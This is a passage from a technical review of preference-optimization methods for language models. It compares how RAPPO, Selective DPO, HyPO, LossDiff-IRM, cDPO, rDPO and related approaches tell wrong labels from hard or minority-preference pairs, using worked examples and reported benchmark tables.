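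The tie comes from the DPO loss and disappears with a loss that leaves out the reference model. Yuan and colleagues write the simplest such loss as −log σ(β × current log-ratio). At the first step, when the current log-ratios equal those of the reference model, the losses of A, B, C and D would be 0.049, 2.127, 0.974 and 0.513. The pairs on which the reference model disagrees most strongly with the label have the highest losses. Plain trimming would therefore drop B, as RAPPO does, and the two rules agree at the first step whenever τ is 1 and the batch contains at least q unaligned pairs. RAPPO's partition matters most when the loss is relative to the reference model and training has gone on long enough for the log-ratios of pairs such as A to fall below their reference values.

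### Response length and the threshold

The ratio in step 2 uses the probabilities of whole responses, so it depends on their length. Suppose a user asks how to descale a kettle. The chosen response explains the steps in 200 tokens with an average log-probability of −1.0 per token, and the rejected one gives a vague answer in 100 tokens with an average of −1.5. The totals are −200 and −150, so the reference log-ratio is −50 and the pair is classed as unaligned, even though the reference model assigns the chosen response a higher average log-probability per token. If chosen responses are usually longer, many correctly labelled pairs will enter the unaligned subset this way.

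The gap between 40 and 54 percent in the AlpacaFarm results suggests that dividing log-probabilities by length would change the subset considerably. *Clear Preferences Leave Traces* (2025) selects pairs by the difference between the reference model's average log-probabilities for the two responses. But it keeps a pair if the difference is large in either direction, regardless of which response is labeled as chosen, so a pair with a swapped label and a wide gap in quality would also pass. In UltraFeedback, with Llama-3-8B as the reference model, pairs that passed higher thresholds had consistently clearer preferences. This supports using a reference model to detect near-ties, but leaves open whether the model's disagreement with a label is evidence against the label.

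Because the ratio compares whole responses, the value of τ should hardly matter. Zhu and colleagues tried 0.8, 1.0 and 1.2, which correspond to log-ratios of −0.22, 0 and 0.18. If reference log-ratios were spread evenly between −50 and 50, only 0.4 percent of pairs would fall between the lowest and highest cutoffs, so all three settings would define almost the same unaligned subset. To change the subset substantially for responses of this length, a trainer would have to change τ by many orders of magnitude. A log-ratio of −20, for example, corresponds to a ratio of about two billionths.

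Some batches may contain fewer than q unaligned pairs. The poster does not cover this case, but presumably RAPPO then drops only those pairs. How often this happens depends on the reference model. When half of all pairs are unaligned, a batch of 32 almost never has fewer than four. If the reference model agreed with 90 percent of the labels, about 60 percent of batches would. RAPPO would then remove fewer pairs, which is an advantage over plain trimming, which removes a fixed number however good the data are.

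### Which wrong labels RAPPO can reach

RAPPO cannot remove a wrong label that the reference model shares. Suppose a user claims that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon. The instructions asked annotators to prefer accurate answers, but a hurried annotator chose the response that agrees with the user over the one that corrects him. If the reference model also favours agreeable answers, the pair is aligned and stays in training however high its loss. This gap matters because a model that learned from human text may well make the same mistakes as annotators.

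The size of the gap depends on how well the reference model judges the true preference. Suppose 20 percent of labels are wrong and the reference model's mistakes are independent of the annotators'.

| Pairs the reference model judges correctly | Unaligned pairs | Wrong labels within the unaligned subset | Wrong labels that RAPPO can reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 56% | 14% | 40% |
| 50% | 50% | 20% | 50% |
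| 60% | 44% | 27% | 60% |
| 90% | 26% | 69% | 90% |

If the reference model picks the better response 60 percent of the time, the unaligned share is close to the 45 percent that Yuan and colleagues measured. The unaligned subset is then only slightly noisier than the data as a whole, and the filter can't remove two in five of the wrong labels because the reference model agrees with them. At 40 percent accuracy, the subset is cleaner than the rest of the data, so confining the filter to it is counterproductive. Accuracy could be this low when measured with whole-response probabilities, if length counts against the better response often enough. At 90 percent, the partition would be very useful, but the reference model would already be good at the task that preference training is supposed to teach.

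After the partition, the rule ranks the unaligned pairs by loss, which may find many of the wrong labels among them. But wrong labels are a small share of that subset. In UltraFeedback, 45 percent of pairs are unaligned, and the low estimate is that 6 percent of all labels are wrong. At that estimate, at most 13 percent of the unaligned pairs would have wrong labels, even if every wrong label fell among them. RAPPO with q = 4 and batches of 32 removes 12.5 percent of all pairs, so at least half of the pairs it removes would have correct labels, even with a perfect ranking.

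Researchers disagree about whether to remove pairs that are correctly labelled but that the reference model gets wrong. Yuan and colleagues train more heavily on these pairs instead of removing them.

### The theoretical claims

Zhu and colleagues state three theorems on their poster but don't list the assumptions. The first, "maximal descent", holds that no other way of selecting samples achieves a larger expected first-order decrease than RAPPO. The first-order decrease is how much one small update should lower an objective, estimated from the slope at the current point.

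The four pairs above show that this cannot be true of every dataset. Suppose one shared feature moves all four log-ratios equally, and let the objective be the loss with every label corrected. Each pair then pulls the model with a strength equal to its gradient weight, in the right direction if the label is correct and in the wrong direction if it is not. The net pull in the right direction is as follows.

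| Which labels are wrong | Keep all four | Drop A (plain trimming) | Drop B (RAPPO) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.00 | 1.12 | 1.27 |
| B | 0.54 | −0.34 | 1.27 |
| A | 0.24 | 1.12 | −0.49 |

RAPPO gives the best update if B is mislabelled. If all the labels are correct, keeping every pair is better, and if A is mislabelled, RAPPO's update moves the model the wrong way. Dividing each total by the number of pairs kept does not change which rule is best in any row. A theorem showing that RAPPO is better in expectation must therefore assume, in some form, that high-loss unaligned pairs tend to work against the objective, which is close to assuming that the filter finds bad examples.

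The second claim, "minimal variance", is that the decrease varies least from one update to another under RAPPO, which would make training steadier. However, the inequality printed under this heading contradicts the claim, because it makes RAPPO's variance at least as high as that of other selection rules. The inequality sign on the poster is presumably reversed.

The third result is a bound on the expected generalization error, which Zhu and colleagues derive from uniform stability. A training procedure is uniformly stable if replacing one training example only slightly changes the resulting model's loss on any example. Such a procedure can't depend heavily on any single example, so the model's loss on new data should be close to its loss on the training data. The argument is slightly more complicated for RAPPO, because replacing one pair in a batch can also change which other pairs it drops.

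Zhu and colleagues describe the resulting bound as tighter than the one for standard DPO. RAPPO's actual error could still be higher than DPO's, because the bound only limits how large the error can be. Such bounds also usually compare performance on the training data with performance on new data from the same source. If the source mislabels a fifth of its pairs, about a fifth of the new pairs will be mislabeled too, so a small gap between the two is little evidence of how well the model follows the preferences that the labels were meant to record.

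### The reported results

The poster covers controlled generation (sentiment and toxicity), summarization, and safety training on PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset with separate judgements of helpfulness and harmlessness. Its main table compares RAPPO with DPO and three DPO variants. Higher reward and lower toxicity are better.

| Method | Reward score | Toxicity (%) |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 1.5513 | 6.30 |
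| DPO-Offset | 1.5526 | 8.11 |
| IPO | 1.5446 | 6.49 |
| SimPO | 1.5537 | 7.49 |
| RAPPO-1 | 1.6625 | 2.64 |
| RAPPO-2 | 1.6790 | 2.60 |
| RAPPO-3 | 1.6811 | 2.28 |

The number after RAPPO appears to be q, but the label on the last row is doubtful. Zhu and colleagues' sensitivity table lists 1.6625 under q = 1, 1.6790 under q = 2, and 1.6811 under q = 4. The best result in the main table therefore comes from removing either three or four pairs from each batch of 32.

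RAPPO scores at least 0.1 higher in reward than any of the four existing methods, which lie within 0.01 of one another. It also cuts toxicity by more than half. Most of the reward gain comes from the first pair removed. Dropping one pair in 32 (q = 1) adds 0.111 to DPO's reward, far more than any change of loss function in the table, and the best setting adds only another 0.019.

That could happen if a few very bad pairs cause most of the harm, but another difference between RAPPO's training runs and the baselines' could produce the same pattern. Running the same code with q = 0, and with one pair dropped at random, would help distinguish these explanations, but the poster includes neither run. It also doesn't include plain trimming, which drops the highest-loss pairs whether or not the reference model disagrees with their labels. Its results therefore can't establish whether RAPPO's distinctive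 step, trimming only from the unaligned subset, helps.

The sensitivity table varies the batch size, τ and q. It gives the following rewards.

| Batch size and τ | q = 1 | q = 2 | q = 4 | q = 8 | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16, τ = 1.0 | 1.7020 | 1.7481 | 1.7333 | 1.7111 | 1.6600 |
| 32, τ = 0.8 | 1.6580 | 1.6720 | 1.6765 | 1.6510 | 1.5537 |
| 32, τ = 1.0 | 1.6625 | 1.6790 | 1.6811 | 1.6432 | 1.5537 |
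| 32, τ = 1.2 | 1.6650 | 1.6805 | 1.6828 | 1.6595 | 1.5537 |

Removing 12.5 percent of the batch (two pairs out of 16, or four out of 32) works best in every row. RAPPO also beats SimPO at every setting with the same batch size, so its advantage doesn't depend on one particular choice of q.

But the batch size matters almost as much as the method. Halving it from 32 to 16 raises SimPO's reward by 0.106, from 1.5537 to 1.6600, while the best RAPPO run at τ = 1.0 and batch size 32 gains 0.127 over SimPO. SimPO at batch size 16 also scores slightly higher than RAPPO at 32 with q = 8. Smaller batches mean more updates in each pass over the data, so the baselines at 32 may have trained too little. At batch size 16, RAPPO's lead over SimPO shrinks to 0.088. The table has no DPO run at that size, so we can't tell how much of RAPPO's lead over DPO would remain with better tuning.

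The poster gives no error bars, so small differences within the table deserve little weight. The three values of τ should select nearly the same pairs when responses are of ordinary length. If they do, the differences between those rows, which range from 0.006 to 0.016, mostly reflect chance variation between runs. The difference between q = 2 and q = 4 at τ = 1.0 is even smaller, at 0.002.

The results for the largest values of q are mixed evidence about how much the ranking by loss contributes. With batches of 16 and half the pairs unaligned, q = 8 would remove about 90 percent of the unaligned pairs, so their order would hardly matter, yet q = 8 still did better than q = 1. With batches of 32, q = 8 removes only a quarter of the batch, and it did worse than q = 1 at all three thresholds. Dropping unaligned pairs at random would directly test the ranking's contribution here too.

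On PKU-SafeRLHF, Zhu and colleagues report a helpfulness of 0.693, up 34.8 percent on DPO, and a harmlessness of 0.357, down 21.0 percent. If these are relative changes, DPO scored about 0.514 and 0.452. The abstract does not define the harmlessness score or indicate which direction is better. It presents the figures as an example of consistent gains, which suggests that the score counts harmful responses, so lower is better. The lower toxicity in the main table fits this reading. But if a higher score means a more harmless model, as the name would usually imply, these results would mean the model had become more willing to answer everything, including dangerous requests. Until the direction of the scale is known, the figure shouldn't count as evidence that RAPPO makes models safer.

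RAPPO could plausibly have the worse effect on some data. Suppose a user asks how to read a partner's private messages secretly. The chosen response declines and suggests talking to the partner, and the rejected one lists spying apps. A reference model trained on thousands of demonstrations of complying with requests may well prefer the list, which makes the pair unaligned. If training on ordinary helpfulness data pushes the model further towards compliance, the pair's loss rises and RAPPO drops it. The label is correct, and the pair is an example of behaviour the reference model lacks, but the pair's log-ratios and loss could be identical to those of a pair whose label an annotator had swapped by accident.

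## Telling hard examples from wrong ones

A hard example and a wrong label can have the same loss, so a trainer needs other evidence to tell them apart. Two examples are how well models that never trained on the pair predict its label, and the effect of reversing that label. *Principled Data Selection for Alignment* reports experiments of both kinds. Its method, Selective DPO, drops up to half of a dataset on the grounds that the pairs are too hard for the model, not that their labels are wrong.

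### How Selective DPO ranks and drops pairs

The paper first tested whether some pairs are reliably harder than others. It defined a pair's learned step as the training step after which its margin stays above 0.4, and tracked 300 UltraFeedback test pairs through 40 DPO runs. The runs covered four models with 2 to 9 billion parameters, each trained on ten different subsets of the data. The models learned the pairs in a similar order in every run. None of the 300 pairs was in the training data, so the order of the training examples can't explain the similarity.

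Finding the learned step means evaluating the model after every update, which is too slow for a whole dataset. Selective DPO uses a cheaper substitute, the held-out loss:

1. Split the data at random into two halves and train a separate DPO model on each.
2. Compute the loss of every pair under the model that did not train on it.
3. Repeat with two new splits. This gives six models in all and three held-out losses per pair, which the method averages.
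4. Keep the pairs with the lowest averages (the easiest half, for UltraFeedback) and train a fresh model on them, from easiest to hardest.

For each of the four models, the average held-out loss had a correlation of 0.92 or 0.93 with the average learned step. Six runs on half the data take as much compute as three full passes, and the final training on the easiest half brings the total to about three and a half times that of one-epoch DPO.

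The table gives results on AlpacaEval 2, where a judge model compares each answer with one from GPT-4 Turbo. The length-controlled win rate corrects for the judge's bias toward longer answers. WPO is a variant of DPO that reweights the preference pairs.

| Starting model and measure | DPO | SimPO | WPO | Selective DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, win rate | 12.5 | 20.8 | 23.7 | 28.9 |
| Mistral-7B, length-controlled | 15.1 | 21.5 | 24.4 | 27.1 |
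| Llama-3-8B, win rate | 15.5 | 20.3 | 22.2 | 25.3 |
| Llama-3-8B, length-controlled | 18.2 | 22.0 | 23.1 | 24.9 |

*Principled Data Selection for Alignment* reports a gain of 9 to 16 percent, measured in percentage points of raw win rate. With length control, the gain is 12.0 points for Mistral and 6.7 for Llama, and the paper lists a tendency towards longer responses among the method's limitations. The DPO scores it uses for comparison are also low. They come from the SimPO paper, while Yuan and colleagues got length-controlled win rates of 22.6 and 24.3 from DPO with the same pretrained models and dataset. Selective DPO would beat those scores by 4.5 and 0.6 points, although the two evaluations differ in some details.

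Most of the benefit came from leaving out the harder pairs, since models that saw the easy pairs in random order did about as well as models that saw them sorted. But leaving pairs out lowered scores on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics. Mistral-7B scored 40.7 percent before preference training, 30.4 after DPO and 14.5 after Selective DPO. Keeping 60 percent of the pairs instead of 50 raised the Selective DPO score to 28.6. The paper attributes the drop to the loss of mathematical examples and to a conversational style that broke the answer format the test requires. The other three models scored between 0.8 and 6.1 points lower with Selective DPO than with DPO.

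### Larger models can use harder pairs

The best evidence that many of the dropped pairs are hard rather than wrong comes from an experiment with three sizes of Qwen-2.5 model. It used Argilla-dpo-mix-7k, a dataset of about 7,000 pairs with a reputation for clean labels. As harder pairs were added to the easiest ones, the win rate rose and then fell. It peaked at 64 percent of the data for the 3-billion-parameter model, 71 percent for the 7-billion one and 81 percent for the 14-billion one.

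About 1,200 pairs lie between the lowest and highest of these shares. A wrong label is wrong for every model, so if most of these pairs were mislabelled, the largest model should not have gained from them. However, the peaks are estimates from parabolas fitted to ten runs per model. Each model also ranked the pairs by its own losses, so the 1,200 pairs are not exactly the same for every model, though pairs that were easy for a small model were usually easy for a larger one. The experiment also does not show what is wrong with the last 19 percent of pairs, since even the largest model did better when trained without them.

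### What reversing the hardest labels can prove

In a more direct test, the paper sorted the Argilla pairs by held-out loss, reversed the labels of the hardest 40 percent, and trained Mistral-7B on the result. Performance still dropped when training reached these pairs. The paper concludes that label noise is not the primary cause of the drop.

The test can't show much more than that, because it reversed the correct labels along with the wrong ones. The hardest 40 percent of 7,000 pairs is 2,800 pairs. If 800 of them had wrong labels, reversing all 2,800 would correct 800 labels and spoil 2,000. Reversal reduces the number of errors only if more than 1,400 of these labels are wrong, which would mean that more than 20 percent of the whole dataset is mislabelled. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) cites noise rates above 20 percent for many preference datasets, but a dataset known for its clean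 labels is unlikely to be one of them. The result therefore rules out the possibility that most of the hard pairs are mislabelled, but a third of them still could be.

A second experiment, on UltraFeedback, reversed only the labels that a separate reward model, ArmoRM, flagged as mistaken. This raised DPO's length-controlled win rate from 15.1 to 15.4 percent for Mistral-7B and from 18.2 to 19.1 percent for Llama-3-8B, much smaller gains than Selective DPO's. This experiment is better evidence than the wholesale reversal if ArmoRM can find the errors, but the correction would miss any mistake that ArmoRM shares with the original labels.

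The paper also prints three pairs from each of three levels of difficulty. Around the 60th percentile of held-out loss, where performance began to fall, the labels were right but the tasks took skill. One task is to add 62,944,725 and 438,869,736,559,012, and another is to translate Japanese into Filipino. Among the pairs with the highest loss, some labels look wrong. In one, a user asks for punctuation in a travel headline. The rejected response supplies it, while the chosen one goes on to describe the coast at length.

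Nine pairs are too few to be conclusive, but they suggest that wrong labels are concentrated at the extreme end of the ranking, with hard examples below them. If so, dropping the worst 5 percent of the data would mainly remove wrong labels, while dropping the worst half would also remove many hard examples.

### Held-out loss and the loss during training

Memorisation can't lower a pair's held-out loss, because the model never trained on that pair. The same is true of losses computed during a single pass, but there an untrained model scores the first pairs and a nearly finished one scores the last. Selective DPO scores every pair with models at the same stage of training, and averaging over three of them removes some of the random variation from any one run.

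This makes held-out loss a better guide to which pairs conflict with the rest of the data, but it doesn't show why they conflict, and it misses systematic errors. If annotators throughout the dataset preferred long answers even when those answers contained a false claim, a model trained on one half would learn the same preference and assign a low loss to the errors in the other half.

Training on a correct hard example, unlike training on a wrong label, should help the model with other pairs. This difference could help tell the two apart, but a pair's held-out loss can't capture it because it doesn't measure the effect of training on that pair.

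### Measuring whether a pair helps with other pairs

In *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) used influence functions to estimate how training on a preference pair affects validation loss. They compared each training pair's gradient with the average gradient over a validation set. When the two gradients point the same way, a small step that lowers the loss on the pair also lowers the validation loss, and the pair has a high influence.

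Zhang and colleagues sorted 5,000 UltraFeedback pairs by influence, divided them into thirds, and continued DPO training on each third separately, using models of about 0.6 billion and 1 billion parameters. Training on the lowest third raised the loss on test pairs and pushed the average margin below zero. Training on the highest third worked well at first, but then the test loss rose while the average margin kept growing. They attribute this to overfitting, in which margins became very large on a few pairs and shrank on many others. Only training on the middle third lowered the test loss steadily.

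Computing the influence of 5,000 pairs took about ten hours with the larger model. Their practical method, LossDiff-IRM, takes about five minutes because it needs no gradients. It uses the margin together with a second score, the loss difference:

loss difference = loss under the current model − loss under a model trained on the validation set

Suppose two pairs both have a loss of 2.1 under the current model, so a ranking by loss alone would treat them alike. Under the validation-trained model, the first pair's loss falls to 0.9 and the second's rises to 2.6, giving differences of 1.2 and −0.5. The first pair looks hard but learnable, since training on other people's preferences made it easier, while the second still conflicts with those preferences.

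The method keeps pairs in the middle range of both scores, so it also drops the very easy pairs that Selective DPO trains on first. The table shows the trained model's percentage win rate against its starting model on UltraFeedback test prompts. Each of the three filters kept 64 percent of the training pairs.

| Training data | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B-Base |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 77.6 | 61.4 |
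| Random selection | 74.8 | 61.5 |
| Reward-model filter | 82.7 | 64.2 |
| LossDiff-IRM | 84.0 | 67.3 |
| Only the pairs that LossDiff-IRM dropped | 64.3 | 54.8 |

The last row matters most for the third premise. If most of the dropped pairs had wrong labels, a model trained on them alone should have become worse than its starting model. Both models improved on these prompts. The dropped pairs were less useful than the others, but most of them probably had correct labels.

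Zhang and colleagues also found that the selected pairs differed between models, with more overlap within a model family than between families. They conclude that a pair can help one model and harm another. This is compatible with the stable learning order in the Selective DPO experiments, because the ranking of pairs by difficulty can be similar across models even if the difficulty at which pairs stop being useful varies.

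The method's weak point is its validation set, which in these experiments was a fifth of the same dataset. If the annotators made a systematic mistake, the validation-trained model learns it too, and the loss difference then favours pairs that repeat it.

### Train less or more on the pairs a model gets wrong

Selective DPO leaves out the pairs that its models find hardest. *Are Easier or Harder Examples Better?*, by Wibisono, Ismail and colleagues, supports training on easy pairs. The study assumed access to an oracle, a reward model whose scores were treated as correct. A pair counted as easier when the gap between the oracle's scores for its two responses was wider. Training on easier pairs gave consistently better results for reward models, DPO, and GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that compares several answers to the same prompt. Training on the easiest 20 percent of the data often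 matched or beat training on the full dataset. The advantage was largest for small base models and persisted when the reward estimates were noisy.

*Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model* (Lin, Lu and colleagues, 2025) reaches a similar result from theory. It finds that, under the Bradley–Terry model, the loss measured on a sample is closer to its expected value when the pairs have larger and more consistent differences in reward. Reward models trained on such pairs were also more accurate.

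Yuan and colleagues argue for the opposite treatment. They object that DPO's gradient weight on a misranked pair shrinks before the model has corrected the ranking, which they call premature satisfaction. Their method, HyPO, replaces the reference log-ratio with zero when it is negative. The table shows the effect for β = 0.1.

| Reference log-ratio | Current log-ratio | DPO weight | HyPO weight |
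|---|---|---|---|
| −30 | −10 | 0.119 | 0.731 |
| −20 | −30 | 0.731 | 0.953 |
| 4 | 24 | 0.119 | 0.119 |

The pair in the first row is improving but still misranked, and HyPO gives it six times as much weight as DPO does. The pair in the second row is the kind that RAPPO drops, and HyPO gives it nearly the maximum weight.

With identical settings, HyPO raised the share of evaluation pairs that Llama-3-8B ranked as labelled from 55.9 to 60.4 percent, and its answers beat those of the DPO model 55.9 percent of the time. The headline result, an average relative improvement of 41.2 percent over DPO, also depends on a better reference model and a fixed extra margin by which the chosen response must win. Averaged over four AlpacaEval scores for Llama-3 models, HyPO beat DPO by 8.9 points with these additions and by 4.7 points without them. Yuan and colleagues assume that labels are generally reliable,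 and acknowledge that HyPO may amplify noise where a label is wrong and the reference model's ranking is right.

Deng, Feng and Lei (2025), in *AMaPO*, share the view that DPO spends too much effort on pairs the model already ranks correctly and too little on the others. They build on SimPO and replace its fixed target margin with one that depends on the pair. Let r be the pair's score (β times the difference in average log-probability per token), and let m and d be the mean and standard deviation of the scores in the batch. The method computes

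g = m × (m − r) / d

and subtracts a target of β × exp(g) from the score if g is positive, or nothing otherwise. Suppose that m and d are both 1 and β is 3, the value that worked best in their tests. A pair with a score of 1.1 has no target and a gradient weight of 0.25. A pair with a score of 0.9 has a target of 3.3 and a weight of 0.92.

The jump comes at the batch mean rather than at zero, so the method also trains hard on many pairs that the model already ranks correctly. If the batch mean is negative, as it might be early in training when the model ranks many pairs contrary to their labels, the formula's effect reverses, and the pairs above the mean get the extra emphasis while the worst-ranked ones get none.

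AMaPO had a higher length-controlled win rate than SimPO for all four starting models, by 1.4 to 4.4 points. But an ablation casts doubt on whether this gain comes from giving well-ranked pairs no target. When Deng and colleagues gave those pairs a target too, the length-controlled win rate fell from 26.3 to 22.3 percent for the base version of Llama-3-8B but rose from 46.1 to 48.6 percent for the instruction-tuned version. The evidence from the instruction-tuned model is itself mixed, because the variant scored worse on MT-Bench. The labels also differed, since the base model trained on UltraFeedback's own pairs and the instruction-tuned model trained on its own answers, ranked by a reward model.

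### Why the studies disagree

Selective DPO, HyPO and AMaPO all beat DPO on UltraFeedback with Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B, so label quality and model size can't explain the whole dispute. The papers also measure difficulty differently. The oracle study counts a pair as hard if the two responses are nearly equal in quality. HyPO intervenes when, before training begins, the reference model assigns a higher probability to the rejected response than to the chosen one. Selective DPO drops a pair if its loss is still high after a model has trained on other pairs.

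A single pair can be hard by one measure and easy by another. For example, the pair whose log-ratio rises from −30 to −10 has a held-out loss of only 0.127 if the rise comes from training on other pairs. Selective DPO would probably keep this pair, and HyPO would train on it harder than DPO does. The two methods conflict over pairs such as the one whose log-ratio falls from −20 to −30 when the model trains on the rest of the data. Selective DPO would probably drop that pair, but HyPO would again train on it harder than DPO does. We found no experiment that sorts pairs by both measures and tests each group separately, so the evidence for HyPO doesn't show that training harder on this second kind of pair helps.

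In *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for LLM Alignment?*, Huang, Wu and colleagues observe that the gap given by an outside reward model and the margin implied by the trained model often lead to contradictory judgements of the same data, and they propose a score that combines the two. A pair with a wide outside gap and a small margin is a promising hard example, because the outside model clearly separates the two responses and the trained model has not yet learned to. A small margin alone is not enough to identify a good example. *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (2025) recommends pairs with small margins because they produce stronger gradients, but a wrong label also produces a strong gradient, in the wrong direction.

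The benefit of removing examples still depends on label quality. *WorldPM* (2025) used a 72-billion-parameter reward model to score preference pairs from Quora and StackExchange, and removed those in which the rejected response scored higher. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on the filtered Quora data improved on every benchmark. With the StackExchange data, the only notable gain was on one benchmark of objective questions. The paper's explanation is that StackExchange has stricter quality control, so fewer of the pairs removed from its data were mislabeled.

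When a program can check the answers, hard examples can be the best to train on. *Hard Examples Are All You Need* (2025) trained models with GRPO on mathematics problems and found that the problems the base model usually failed were the most effective. Under GRPO, a model learns nothing from a problem if all its sampled answers get the same reward, and hard problems more often produced mixed rewards. The oracle study, which also used GRPO, favoured easy examples, but it defined difficulty by a reward gap rather than by how often the base model failed.

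The best choice of data also depends on the training method. *Mixed Preference Optimization* (2024) reports that a model trained with DPO reached a reward of 1.907 using 20,000 easy HH-RLHF pairs and 1.859 using all 80,000. PPO, the usual reinforcement learning method in RLHF, did best with the full set. PPO trains the language model on its own responses to the prompts, so a bad label affects the language model only through the reward model.

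The Qwen results and the oracle study both suggest that small models benefit most from dropping hard pairs. The largest Qwen model tested had 14 billion parameters. If the trend continues, a much larger model would lose more than it gained from a filter that removes half the data.

### Uncommon but valid preferences

The high-loss tail of preference data includes minority opinions. Because the model's input doesn't identify the annotator, trimming that tail can remove a much larger share of one group's labels than of another's. Suppose 1,000 similar pairs each contain a blunt answer and a diplomatic one. A large group of annotators labelled 900 of the pairs and preferred the blunt answer in 10 percent of them. A small group labelled the other 100 and preferred the blunt answer in 70 percent. The 160 labels favouring the blunt answer, 90 from the large group and 70 from the small one, all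 have about the same high loss. A filter that removes these pairs discards 10 percent of the large group's labels and 70 percent of the small group's, although every label is a real preference.

Methods that use several labels per pair have the same difficulty. Huang, Zong and colleagues, in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026), propose RGPO, which estimates how reliable each annotator is, infers a "ground truth" label for each pair, then gives more weight to pairs with a strong consensus. The estimate uses expectation-maximisation, which alternates between inferring the labels from the annotators' votes and judging the annotators against those labels. According to the paper, the procedure also filters out inconsistent samples that would otherwise confuse the model.

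Unlike a loss filter, RGPO can separate a careless annotator from a hard pair, because a careless annotator also disagrees with colleagues on easy pairs. But an annotator with consistent minority tastes often disagrees with colleagues too. If two out of ten annotators consistently prefer short answers and match the majority on only 40 of 100 pairs, a standard estimate based on agreement puts their reliability at 40 percent. That is worse than guessing between two options, so their votes would count as evidence for the answer they rejected. The approach makes sense when each question has a right answer, but on questions of taste it treats the majority's preference as correct.

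Filtering out annotators who contradict themselves is fairer to a consistent minority, but it still changes the preferences recorded in the data. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's verdict on whether content was harmful for 18.6 percent of prompts and shifted average ratings by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale. The paper finds that the inconsistency skews ratings in a particular direction, since removing purely random error should have left the averages about the same.

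*Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (2026) treats conflict with the majority as a reason to keep a preference pair. To train a reward model for a minority group, it compares the group's labels with the judgements of a general reward model and discards the pairs on which they agree, because these reflect only generic preferences. This leaves between a third and a half of the data. A developer who used the same general model to filter out errors would keep the pairs on which they agree and might discard the rest as noise.

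We found no study that reports which groups of annotators have their labels removed when preference data is filtered by loss. This would be simple to measure if datasets recorded which annotator made each choice. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025), which calls for the release of individual annotators' preferences, notes that HelpSteer2 first published only the mean of its annotators' scores and added the individual scores later. Some selection also happens before a dataset exists. *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes one project that relied on a "super group" of annotators chosen for their high agreement with experts.

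Two older methods for classifiers, both from 2021, assume that high-loss examples may belong to a neglected group. One of them, Just Train Twice, trains a model briefly, collects the training examples it gets wrong, and trains a second model in which those examples count several times. This helps groups on which the first model did poorly, but it also gives more weight to any wrong labels among the collected examples.

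DORO is designed to avoid that side effect. It modifies distributionally robust optimisation, which concentrates training on whichever part of the data currently has the highest loss. DORO first discards a small share of examples with the very highest losses as probable errors, then concentrates on the remaining high-loss examples. This would suit the pairs printed in the Selective DPO paper, where wrong labels have the highest losses and hard but correct examples have lower ones. It would fail where annotators make their mistakes on close pairs, because the highest losses can then come from labels that reflect an annotator's sincere minority preference.

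## Capping, reweighting or relabelling instead of removing

Trimming gives a suspicious pair a weight of zero, but a trainer can also keep the pair and reduce its weight, cap its influence or reverse its label. The best choice depends on how often suspicious pairs are actually mislabelled. Removing a pair wastes it if the label was right, while keeping it at a lower weight does some harm if the label was wrong. Reversing the label helps the most if it was wrong but does the most damage if it was right.

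### One batch under ten treatments

Suppose a batch has ten pairs, eight with a margin of 2 and two with a margin of −2. Under DPO, the gradient weight is 0.119 for each pair at 2 and 0.881 for each pair at −2.

Capping a pair's loss has a very different effect from capping its gradient weight. If training caps the loss at 1.5, the loss of a pair with a margin of −2 no longer changes with the margin, so its gradient is zero and the cap has the same effect as trimming the pair. Capping the gradient weight at 0.5 instead leaves the pair with more than half its influence.

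Other methods train on a mixture of the recorded label and the reversed one. If the reversed label gets a share m of the loss, the gradient weight becomes

σ(−s) − m

which is DPO's weight minus m. cDPO, which Mitchell described in a 2023 note, sets m to the assumed noise rate for every pair. With m = 0.2, a pair at −2 keeps a weight of 0.681. A pair at 2 gets −0.081, so training pulls its margin back down towards 1.39, where the model gives the label a probability of 80 percent. cDPO therefore restrains the model's confidence everywhere and does little about suspicious pairs in particular.

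rDPO, by Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), uses a loss whose average over random flips equals the DPO loss on clean labels. For a noise rate ε, that loss is

( (1 − ε) × loss on the label − ε × loss on the reversed label ) / (1 − 2ε)

This loss equals the DPO loss minus s × ε/(1 − 2ε), so every pair's weight rises by the same constant, 0.333 when ε is 0.2. The pair at −2 gets 1.214, more than under DPO, but the correction works on the sum over all pairs. If one shared feature moves all ten margins and the two pairs at −2 have swapped labels, the eight correct pairs contribute 3.62 in the right direction and the two wrong ones contribute 2.43 in the opposite direction. The difference, 1.19, is exactly what DPO would give if all ten labels were correct. With the two wrong labels, DPO gives −0.81.

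Dr. DPO, by Wu, Xie and colleagues, replaces the average loss of a batch with

−β′ × log( average of exp(−loss/β′) )

where a smaller β′ gives less influence to high losses. When β′ is 1, exp(−loss) is the probability that the model gives the recorded label. Each pair's DPO weight is multiplied by this probability and divided by the batch average of it, which makes the weight 0.144 for all ten pairs. For a given batch, this loss is lowest where the average of σ(−s) is lowest, and σ(−s) is the symmetric term that ROPO adds to the DPO loss. With this setting, Dr. DPO therefore shares that term's tolerance of random flips, whose rate the trainer doesn't need to know, and its drawback of pushing divided preferences towards unanimity.

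The table lists these weights and those of CompassDPO and RE-PO, two methods explained below. It uses an assumed noise rate of 20 percent for methods that require one.

| Treatment | Weight at 2 | Weight at −2 | As the loss grows further | What the trainer must supply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.119 | 0.881 | Levels off at 1 | Nothing extra |
| Trimming the two highest losses | 0.119 | 0 | Stays at 0 | Share to remove |
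| Loss capped at 1.5 | 0.119 | 0 | Stays at 0 | Cap |
| Gradient weight capped at 0.5 | 0.119 | 0.5 | Stays at 0.5 | Cap |
| CompassDPO, soft cap only | 0.119 | 0.029 | Falls to 0 | Start of the tail, range of cap strengths |
| cDPO | −0.081 | 0.681 | Levels off at 0.8 | Noise rate |
| rDPO | 0.452 | 1.214 | Levels off at 1.33 | Noise rate, and flips must be random |
| Dr. DPO, β′ = 1 | 0.144 | 0.144 | Falls to 0 | β′ |
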